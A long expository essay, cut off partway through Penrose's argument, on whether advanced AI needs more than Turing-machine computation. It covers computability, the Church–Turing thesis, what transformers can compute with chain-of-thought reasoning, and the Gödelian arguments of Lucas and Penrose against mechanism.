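# Does advanced AI need more than Turing-machine computation? Intelligence, computability and reasoning without data

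## What does it mean to say that intelligence is computation?

The claim that intelligence is computation means that some step-by-step procedure, which a programmer can write down and a computer can run, could do everything a generally intelligent being does. General intelligence here means the ability to reach goals and solve problems across very many kinds of task, judged by what a system does. Logicians, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over the claim since the 1940s. Two assertions illustrate how far apart their views are.

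One claim is that a machine could never do what a mathematician does. The physicist Roger Penrose and others have argued this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about arithmetical truths that a formal system cannot prove. The other claim is that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, could work out physics from a few frames of video. In *That Alien Message*, the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that such a mind would be considering Einstein's general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

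AI's mathematical results in 2026 bear on the claim about mathematicians. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems solved by AI since September.

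After that, nobody can maintain that research mathematics as such is beyond machines. But the conclusion of the argument from Gödel's theorem is that for any given machine there is some truth that a person can see and the machine cannot prove, and a list of solved problems, however long, does not affect that conclusion. A proof in number theory also does not show how well the same system would do in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that this kind of skill does not carry far beyond mathematics and coding.

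### Turing machines

A "computer" used to be a person who calculated by rote, and thousands of clerks did this job in offices and research establishments. The English mathematician Alan Turing wanted to describe exactly what such a person does. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) reduced the work to a machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's current state together determine what it does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change state.

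Turing's first example has four states, lettered A to D in the table below, and starts in state A on a blank tape.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | print 0, move right | B |
| B | move right | C |
| C | print 1, move right | D |
| D | move right | A |

The machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, using every other square because Turing kept the squares in between for rough notes. Running forever suited his purpose, since he was interested in numbers with endless expansions. It is just as easy to write a machine that takes a question and stops with an answer. For example, to add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a machine can start at the left end and follow two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, print a stroke and halt. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer for every input.

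Turing then encoded each machine's table of instructions as a number by writing the instructions as strings of letters and replacing the letters with digits. The number for the four-line machine above has 47 digits. He also specified in full a single universal machine that reads the description of any other machine from its tape, as data, and carries out that machine's steps. Nearly every modern computer has the same basic logical design as this universal machine, so a cheap phone could compute any function that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

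### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Because programs can take any program as input, including themselves, there are problems that no program can solve. One is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Turing proved a closely related result in 1936, when he showed that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. The logician Martin Davis introduced the halting problem itself in the early 1950s (*The Church-Turing Thesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

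To prove this, suppose that a program H solves the problem, so that for any program p and any input x, H finishes and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given a program p, D uses H to check whether p stops when its input is its own text. D then does the opposite: it loops forever if H reports "stops", and it stops if H reports "runs forever".

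Now suppose D runs on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that D runs forever, and H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have reported that D stops, and H was wrong again. So no such program as H exists.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, in the same order. Each cell records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. D reverses every entry on the diagonal, where a program is given its own text, so it differs from each row in at least one place and cannot be any of the programs in the table.

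Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, no Turing machine can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Rice's theorem and the halting proof rule out a single method that covers every program, but people can often settle the matter for one program, by proof or by watching it stop. The stroke-adding machine, for example, halts on every finite row. For any one program and input, some machine always gives the right verdict, because one machine can always print "stops", another can always print "runs forever", and one of those answers is correct. Rice's theorem alone therefore does not show that a particular AI system is beyond analysis.

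### Three versions of the Church–Turing thesis

These results concern Turing machines. Applying them to people or to the physical world requires a further premise, and writers use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for at least three different premises of this kind.

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The rules must be exact and finite in number. They must produce the result in finitely many steps and require no insight or ingenuity, and no equipment beyond paper and pencil. Turing argued from the limits of a person calculating this way. Such a person can use only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. They can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance,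 and have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Church had reached the same class of functions by a very different route, and this agreement is further evidence for the thesis. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved mathematically. He described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

The Church-Turing thesis excludes insight by definition, so it cannot by itself show that everything a mathematician does is computable, though people often use it as if it could. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, states it as the claim that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. Sevilla Molina and Rogstad, in *Church-Turing thesis*, word it to cover every function computable by physical means. Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, collected similar statements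 from philosophers and computer scientists, and objected that Turing had analysed a human being with pencil and paper and had claimed nothing about machines in general. They are right about the history, but that does not settle whether the wider claims are true.

One of these wider claims is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. The logician Robin Gandy separated it from Turing's thesis in 1980. The agreement between Turing and Church does not support it, because both men were describing rote calculation. Hypercomputation, the hypothetical computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute, would refute the physical thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

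The physicist David Deutsch published a third version in 1985. He proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be built from finite resources. He argued that an ordinary Turing machine could not do this, because the possible states of a system in classical physics form a continuum and a Turing machine is discrete. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead, but did not prove that it would be enough. A milder version, now common among philosophers, requires only that a Turing machine can simulate each finite system to any chosen accuracy.

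Quantum computers, Deutsch's choice of machine, cannot solve the halting problem any more than Turing machines can. The state of *n* quantum bits amounts to a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation of the computer multiplies that list by a known matrix. A Turing machine can do this arithmetic to any accuracy, so it can calculate the probability of each result. It cannot reproduce the random outcome of a particular run, but a random outcome is not the value of a function. However, fifty quantum bits already require about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each further bit doubles the list. A quantum computer may therefore be far faster at certain tasks, of which factoring whole numbers by Peter Shor's 1994 method is the standard example, but it computes no new functions. The possible speedup casts doubt on a separate claim, the extended Church–Turing thesis, that if any device finishes a task in *T* steps,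 a Turing machine can finish it in at most *Tᵏ* steps for some fixed *k*.

### Behaviour, computation and consciousness

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) puts the same idea in terms of computability theory, describing AI as the inquiry into how much of cognition is computable. Only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This reasonably places the burden of proof on those who claim that some cognition is not computable, but it does not show that cognition is computable. Rapaport concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical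 reason why AI should fail.

One worry is that the claim that intelligence is computation is trivial. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and no tape), provided we can match physical states to computational ones however we like. A pail of water would then run any program, and we would learn nothing about brains from being told that they compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reviews the replies. The matching is done only once the sequence of states is known, so nobody could use the pail to find anything out. It also leaves open what the pail would have done under different conditions, whereas a real program fixes that in advance. The worry is smaller still for a claim about intelligent behaviour, because a pail of water does not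 produce answers.

Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce replies that a Chinese speaker finds sensible. Searle concluded that running a program does not amount to understanding, even if the replies are good. In 1992 he wrote that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, though he based this on Church's thesis, which does not establish it. Rapaport observes that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whatever one thinks of the result. Similarly, a proof found by a computer is a proof whether or not the computer experienced anything while finding it. Consciousness is relevant to intelligence only where someone argues that a system without it would fail at a task, as do those who hold that mathematicians see certain truths through conscious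 understanding.

### Four reasons why a machine might fail

Someone who claims that no machine could do a task may mean that it is uncomputable, that it is intractable, that nobody can model the system involved, or that the necessary data are missing. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims. For example, critics show that perfect prediction is uncomputable and conclude that good prediction is impossible too, while enthusiasts imagine unlimited computing power and assume that observation hardly matters.

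No Turing machine, however fast, can solve an uncomputable task such as the halting problem. But a task can be uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many questions. If the list of possible questions is finite, some Turing machine stores all the right answers in a table. The halting problem for programs of under a thousand characters, run without input, is computable in the sense that such a machine exists, although no one could compile its table.

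A task is tractable if a machine can finish it with an amount of time and memory that could be available in practice. Many computable tasks are intractable. For example, a truth table can always show whether a formula of propositional logic is true in all circumstances, but each extra variable doubles the number of rows. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Programs can still handle many far larger formulas by exploiting patterns and skipping most of the table, so a task that is intractable in the worst case may be solvable in most cases that matter in practice.

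Being hard to model is different from being uncomputable. A system may obey computable laws even though nobody can describe it well enough to predict it, because it has too many interacting parts or because no instrument can measure its state finely enough. A living cell, for example, may be computable down to the last molecule even if nobody can build a usable model of it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make roughly this argument about the human mind. Conversely, an exact description doesn't guarantee computability. The halting function can be defined exactly in one sentence, but no program can compute it.

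No amount of computing can make up for missing data. If a coin lies under a cup, a machine of unlimited speed, even one that could solve the halting problem, could not tell which side is up unless it had observed something connected with the coin. Yudkowsky, though optimistic about superintelligence, accepts the general rule that one additional bit of observation cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability among the hypotheses. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is a little over a million), however clever the reasoner is.

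### Four meanings of reasoning from nothing

Ex nihilo reasoning means reaching conclusions about the world from no observations, or from far fewer than people needed. How serious this shortage of data is depends on what the reasoner starts with, and people apply the idea to at least four different situations.

In the simplest case, the reasoner has no data and no prior, which is the weight it would give each hypothesis before seeing any data. Without a prior, it has no reason to favour a world where apples fall rather than one where they rise. It can still use the truths of logic, but these hold in both worlds, so they can't help it choose between them.

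A reasoner with a prior but no data is better off, because it has definite expectations before its first observation. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, halving the weight for each extra bit. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter than a rival's therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight. How good the resulting expectations are depends on whether the actual world is simple by the same measure, which the reasoner cannot check without observing it.

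Deduction from accepted axioms is a different case, and machines have already gone a long way with it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required no telescope or laboratory. It drew out something implicit in the axioms of mathematics that people had failed to extract in 167 years. Such a deduction becomes knowledge of the world only when somebody has reason to think that the world satisfies the axioms. For example, as Yudkowsky notes in passing, Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Mathematicians could prove that such spaces were consistent, but astronomical measurements were needed to show that gravity bends light as Einstein's theory requires.

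Yudkowsky's apple is an example of the remaining situation, in which a reasoner draws new conclusions from few or old data. The reasoner in that example has three frames of video. In the story that leads up to it, a civilisation of brilliant physicists receives 4,194,304 bits through flickering stars and then has ten years to think before more arrive. The point of the story is that people use their observations very inefficiently, and the objection that one cannot learn from no data at all does not address it. An astronomer who finds an unnoticed regularity in a century-old catalogue is also in this situation, as is an AI system that has read the scientific literature and proposes a law that fits the published measurements. Both use observations that other people recorded and make no new ones.

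## Do today's AI systems use the full power of a Turing machine?

Strictly speaking, no physical computer has the full power of a Turing machine, because its memory is fixed. It is a finite automaton. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, so its memory can be in two to that power different states. The halting problem is solvable for such a machine. If a deterministic computer receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. An observer could therefore, in principle, watch until the program either stops or repeats a state, though this could take many times the age of the universe.

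The Turing machine is still the better model, because a list of the laptop's states would explain nothing about what it does. The method for adding two numbers is the same for ten digits as for ten million, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. If the memory runs out, the owner can buy more and run the same program. Turing's clerk would also run out of paper eventually. The useful question about an AI system is therefore whether it could carry out any procedure if somebody kept supplying it with memory.

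### One pass through a transformer

Essentially all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores every position against the positions before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the vectors in those proportions. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the last token's vector gives a probability for every possible next token. To produce longer text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

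Each layer of the network processes all positions at once, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this structure to prove, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is constant and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

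The theorem assumes that each number inside the network has a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that the small networks in each layer need correspondingly little memory. Real models are more restricted, with a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), fixed precision confines one pass to the circuits without majority gates. Extra precision does not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

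Tracking shuffled cups probably lies outside TC⁰. The task is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of instructions rearranges them. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can do this for a list of any length. But it follows the instructions one at a time, and most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuits of reasonable size can do the same task. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on a permutation task of this kind. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five.

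Nobody has proved the belief about circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it does, the theorem excludes very little of practical interest. The theorem also concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, a transformer may easily solve short instances of a problem outside TC⁰.

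### Writing out the steps

A language model can work over several passes by generating intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Every later pass can use these tokens. In the cup task, the model can write down the new order after each instruction, so each pass has to apply only one rearrangement. The text serves as working memory, and the model can do more operations in sequence on larger problems.

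A transformer can simulate a Turing machine in this way without writing out the whole tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it printed and the direction it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position and uses attention to retrieve the symbol printed when the machine was last there. The machine's table of rules then determines the next token.

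How much this adds depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved the results in the middle three rows of the table.

| Steps written out for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory |
| about *n* | everything a finite automaton can do, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time or more than linear memory |
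| a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| no limit | everything a Turing machine can compute |

The upper limits in those three rows hold for ordinary designs, but the proofs of what transformers can do assume somewhat idealised ones. Attention must spread its weight equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignore the rest, and no position may attend to itself. Each layer must be able to rescale a selected part of a vector, and precision must grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues showed that with constant precision, and vectors that lengthen slightly as the input grows, a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates in *T* steps, for any polynomial *T*.

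Running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice, as Merrill and Sabharwal remark, even though theorists often treat polynomial-time computation as tractable.

### Reaching Turing power

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave an early proof that transformers with unlimited steps are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The proof assumed unlimited numerical precision and a context window (the text the model can take in at once) that grows without limit. It also used hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. Real models use a smoother function, softmax, which gives every position some weight.

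Work since 2025 has removed some of these assumptions but introduced other limitations. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved the result for softmax by simulating a machine that stores whole numbers in a few counters, because softmax attention is well suited to counting. Their construction needs exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it imitates, and its precision must grow in proportion to the machine's running time. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) kept the whole model at a constant size, but it needs a context window as long as the stretch of tape the machine uses.

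*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives the construction closest to real models. It uses softmax and rounds its numbers much as commercial systems do. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a standard 16-bit format would be enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the number of layers and the vector length must grow with the logarithm of the context length.

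Each of these proofs lets some part of the system grow. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such results describe a family of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window and fixed precision. They are right that Turing-completeness, in its standard sense, requires one fixed system to handle inputs of every length, and the model alone does not meet that standard. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer of finite precision can do exact arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding makes its position codes repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero. Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem, because any one token has less influence on the output as the input gets longer. When the answer depends on a single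 digit, the margin between the right answer and a wrong one therefore keeps shrinking.

The whole system's computing power therefore depends on the software around the model, particularly on how it handles text that outgrows the window. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can replace older text with a summary. Cui and colleagues show that a simple system of this kind has only constant memory, so it cannot check palindromes or binary additions of every length. If the software instead treats the text as a queue, taking tokens from the front and adding the model's output at the back, the system has memory proportional to the input. The system reaches full Turing power if it can read and write an external memory or, trivially, if it can run Python programs.

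Researchers have confirmed this on actual models. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external store through a simple text-matching program. Without retraining, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the separate store by using the text as a queue. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. A few of the rules add two symbols at a time, which allows the text to grow. If every rule added only one, the memory would stay proportional to the input.

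Even an untrained model can do this. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the rules to 1,857 and got Llama 4 to follow them all. They then did the same with networks with random weights, although they had to train separate networks to translate symbols into and out of a form the random networks could use. They conclude that language models' failures on reasoning tasks do not come from inherent computational limits. This holds for a model running in such a loop, but not for one that has to answer in a single pass.

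Turing-completeness is evidently easy to achieve and is no sign of intelligence, since a component only has to apply a finite table of rules without error, as long as something else supplies the memory. But it affects how to interpret failure. When an AI system cannot do something that people can, the cause may be too few steps, too little memory or inadequate training. Nobody has reason to suspect that the task requires more than a Turing machine until these explanations have been ruled out.

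### What training finds

Theorems about what transformers can do show that suitable weights exist. Training has to find those weights by making many small adjustments that reduce the error on examples, and it may fail. The standard illustration is parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Parity lies within TC⁰, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes it exactly, but ordinary training fails to find such a solution. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In the single-layer models it examines, the set of weights that solve parity exactly has zero volume once the input is more than one token longer than the network is wide.

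Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy, because predictions of ease often rest on weights that a theorist chose by hand. On parity, small transformers could not even fit their training data, which points to a problem with training rather than expressive power. Theories can also underestimate what transformers can do. Those that assume hard attention imply that transformers cannot tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but trained models learn to do this and still succeed on longer strings.

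Writing out intermediate steps does not remove the difficulty. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) considered an idealised learner that trains on short problems and is then tested on longer ones. With a fixed set of tokens, success on the longer problems is guaranteed only within TC⁰, even with written-out reasoning. The main obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed repeatedly. Kraus and colleagues overcame both by giving each square of the simulated tape its own "signpost" token and recording only changes of value. The learner can then learn to simulate any Turing machine, but its vocabulary has to grow with the size of the problem. In experiments, the same techniques helped small transformers with longer instances of parity and permutation tasks.

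*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track changing states step by step, including in tasks that probably lie outside TC⁰. Further training on the model's own solutions lets it handle longer problems. These positive results are compatible with the barrier that Kraus and colleagues found, which rules out only a guarantee for every longer test length.

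Brösamle and Eckstein's experiments show how much the arrangement of memory can matter. They trained small transformers to imitate a search that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and backtracking. Six-layer models that kept all their working in the context did badly on the longest searches, of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers largely fixed this, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. They also trained a larger model, which summarised its progress at intervals, only on puzzles needing up to 4,096 tokens of working. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took between one and nine million tokens. The search needs no more memory for a hard puzzle than for an easy one, so every segment of the work resembled those the model had seen in training.

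Greater expressive power can even make learning harder. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that some computable yes-or-no function fits any finite set of examples, whatever answers are attached to them. If a learner treats all these functions alike, it can't use the examples it has seen to predict the answers for new ones. No fixed number of examples can then guarantee good predictions for every possible source of data. To learn well from limited data, a system must favour some functions over others from the start.

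## Does Gödel's theorem show that human mathematicians outdo every machine?

The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns a limit on AI systems that more steps, more memory and better training would not remove. Its defenders hold that every possible machine misses some arithmetical truth that a human mathematician can recognise. The theorem itself is undisputed, but most logicians think the argument fails to show that people escape the limit it sets for machines.

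### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has axioms for addition and multiplication, plus a scheme for mathematical induction. A Turing machine can print all the theorems of such a system by checking every possible proof in turn. Conversely, for any machine that prints arithmetical statements, there is a formal system whose theorems are those statements and whatever follows from them. Results about formal systems therefore apply to machines.

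A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent systems that contain a certain amount of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states them in general form. The first is that any such system has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

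Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so statements about proofs become statements about numbers. For a system F, a program can check whether the number *y* encodes a proof of the formula numbered *x*, and F can express this relation in arithmetic. Gödel then constructed a sentence G, with number *g*, that is equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of formula *g*". Since *g* is G's own number, G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

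Suppose F did prove G. Some number would encode the proof, and a calculation in F would confirm this, so F would also prove that G is provable. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore does not prove G, and G is true. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in Peano arithmetic, which proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G", as *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) explains. The second theorem follows because if F could prove its own consistency, it could combine that proof with this statement to prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

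Penrose preferred a version about programs. Suppose a machine A examines a program and an input, and stops only if the program runs forever on that input. If all programs are numbered, then some program *k* responds to any number *n* by running A on program *n* with input *n*. When program *k* receives its own number, it runs A on program *k* with input *k*. If A stopped, program *k* would stop too, yet A stops only if program *k* runs forever. So A never stops, and program *k* runs forever. Anyone who trusts A can work out that program *k* runs forever on input *k*, even though A never stops to indicate it.

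### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas read a paper on Gödel's theorem to the Oxford Philosophical Society on October 30, 1959. His argument, as printed in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961), runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and initial assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
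2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning defeats any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

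An engineer could add the missing sentence as an axiom, or program the machine to go on adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replied that the result is a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own, and he was right, because a finite rule still generates all the new axioms. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person could only ever triumph over one machine at a time, but Lucas thought one was enough. He was asking whether a mind could be the same as some machine, not whether minds are better, and he expected machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect. He described the debate as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that a mind could be a machine, has to go first and name the machine.

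### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The problem is in step 3, because Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. When Lucas tried the argument on Hilary Putnam, Putnam objected that a person would need to know that the system was consistent. Without that knowledge, the person has only the conditional statement, which the machine can also prove.

People have good grounds for thinking that some systems are consistent. *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003) gives the example of Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond the whole numbers. But machines can go outside Peano arithmetic too. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) points out that second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and third-order arithmetic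 proves the same of second-order arithmetic. A machine that runs the stronger system can therefore prove the weaker one's Gödel sentence. A person can have an advantage over this machine only with some reason to trust the stronger system, and a machine with a still stronger system can then match the person again.

For most systems nobody has such a reason. Koellner's example was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, which is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was still open when Koellner wrote, and no mathematician could vouch for that system's Gödel sentence until its proof in November 2026. To judge every system correctly, people would need to recognise every program that never halts, which no Turing machine can do, so an argument that starts by granting people this ability assumes its conclusion.

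A person also cannot affirm the Gödel sentence of every machine. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Someone who affirmed all these sentences would therefore affirm some that elementary arithmetic refutes. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, proves general theorems that imply that Lucas's arithmetic is inconsistent.

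Lucas tried to shift the burden to the mechanist. If the mechanist will not vouch for the machine's consistency, he argued, the machine is not a plausible model of a mind, because an inconsistent system proves everything and people do not assert everything. If the mechanist does vouch for it, the person can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. But a mechanist may believe the machine is consistent without being able to prove it. And if the person learns of its consistency from the mechanist, a machine given the same information could draw the same conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related point in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), a review of Penrose. He argued that nothing prevents a system from learning by outside means, such as perception, that it is consistent, and that a contradiction would arise only if the system could establish this entirely from its own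 resources.

Lucas also argued that people can go on adding Gödel sentences after any fixed rule runs out. To keep count of the additions past infinity, they need names for transfinite ordinals, which extend the ordinary counting numbers, and no algorithm can supply all the names. Feferman agrees that no mechanical procedure laid down in advance can complete the process, but that doesn't show that people always can. Lucas relied on human ingenuity to find a new name whenever one was needed, and acknowledged that he had no single argument covering every case. His conclusion therefore depends on confidence that ingenuity has no limit, which is close to what he set out to prove.

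### A machine that cannot identify itself

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. Lucas answered that a person who is a machine must be a definite machine, and that it must in principle be possible to know which. He added that other mathematicians, and computers, could help work out its Gödel sentence. But a person could be a definite machine and still be unable to establish that it is consistent. Even a complete printout of the program running in somebody's brain would not show that the program produced only truths.

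Koellner makes Benacerraf's possibility precise. He uses a formal system called EAT, which describes an idealised mathematician and includes the principles that Lucas's argument seems to need. This mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what they know. Whatever they know is true, and when they know something, they know that they know it. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims about machines are compatible with these principles. In the table, a machine "matches" the mathematician if it produces exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can prove.

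| Claim | Compatible with the principles? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the ideal mathematician | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some machine matches them | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mathematician knows to be their match | No (Reinhardt) |

The ideal mathematician could know that they were a machine without knowing which one, just as a detective can be sure that one of the guests is the thief without knowing which guest it is. Lucas's reasoning rules out only the claim in the last row. Reinhardt and Carlson showed only that these principles cannot refute the idea that the mind is a machine. A defender of Lucas would have to add another principle, and Koellner finds it hard to see what other principle Lucas was using.

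### Penrose's versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the whole community of mathematicians, whereas Lucas had considered one person at a time. An algorithm is sound if it yields only truths, and Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm that they can know to be sound. His critics mostly accept this, but mathematicians could still rely on a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish.

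In the 1994 book Penrose argued against this possibility. He thought that one could write out the algorithm as axioms and rules of inference, and that mathematicians would recognise each as correct, since they do not rely on principles they find dubious. Chalmers replied that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network. An equivalent set of axioms and rules would exist, but a single rule could be as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was valid.

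Replying to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but argued that it was far-fetched, because it would have to settle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and that ability could not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He proposed instead that evolution had favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is a reasonable account of how mathematical ability arose, but it gives no reason to think that the capacity is non-computable. Developers have since trained neural networks to do research mathematics, and nobody can read their weights as a list of evident axioms. These networks make mistakes, so they are not the perfectly sound algorithm that Penrose had in mind, but they show that mathematical ability can arise in a program too complicated for its makers to fully understand.

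Penrose's 1994 book also contained a new argument, which most reviewers missed. A mathematician who is shown a formal system F reasons like this:

1. Suppose F captures every method of proof open to people. Call this supposition "I am F".
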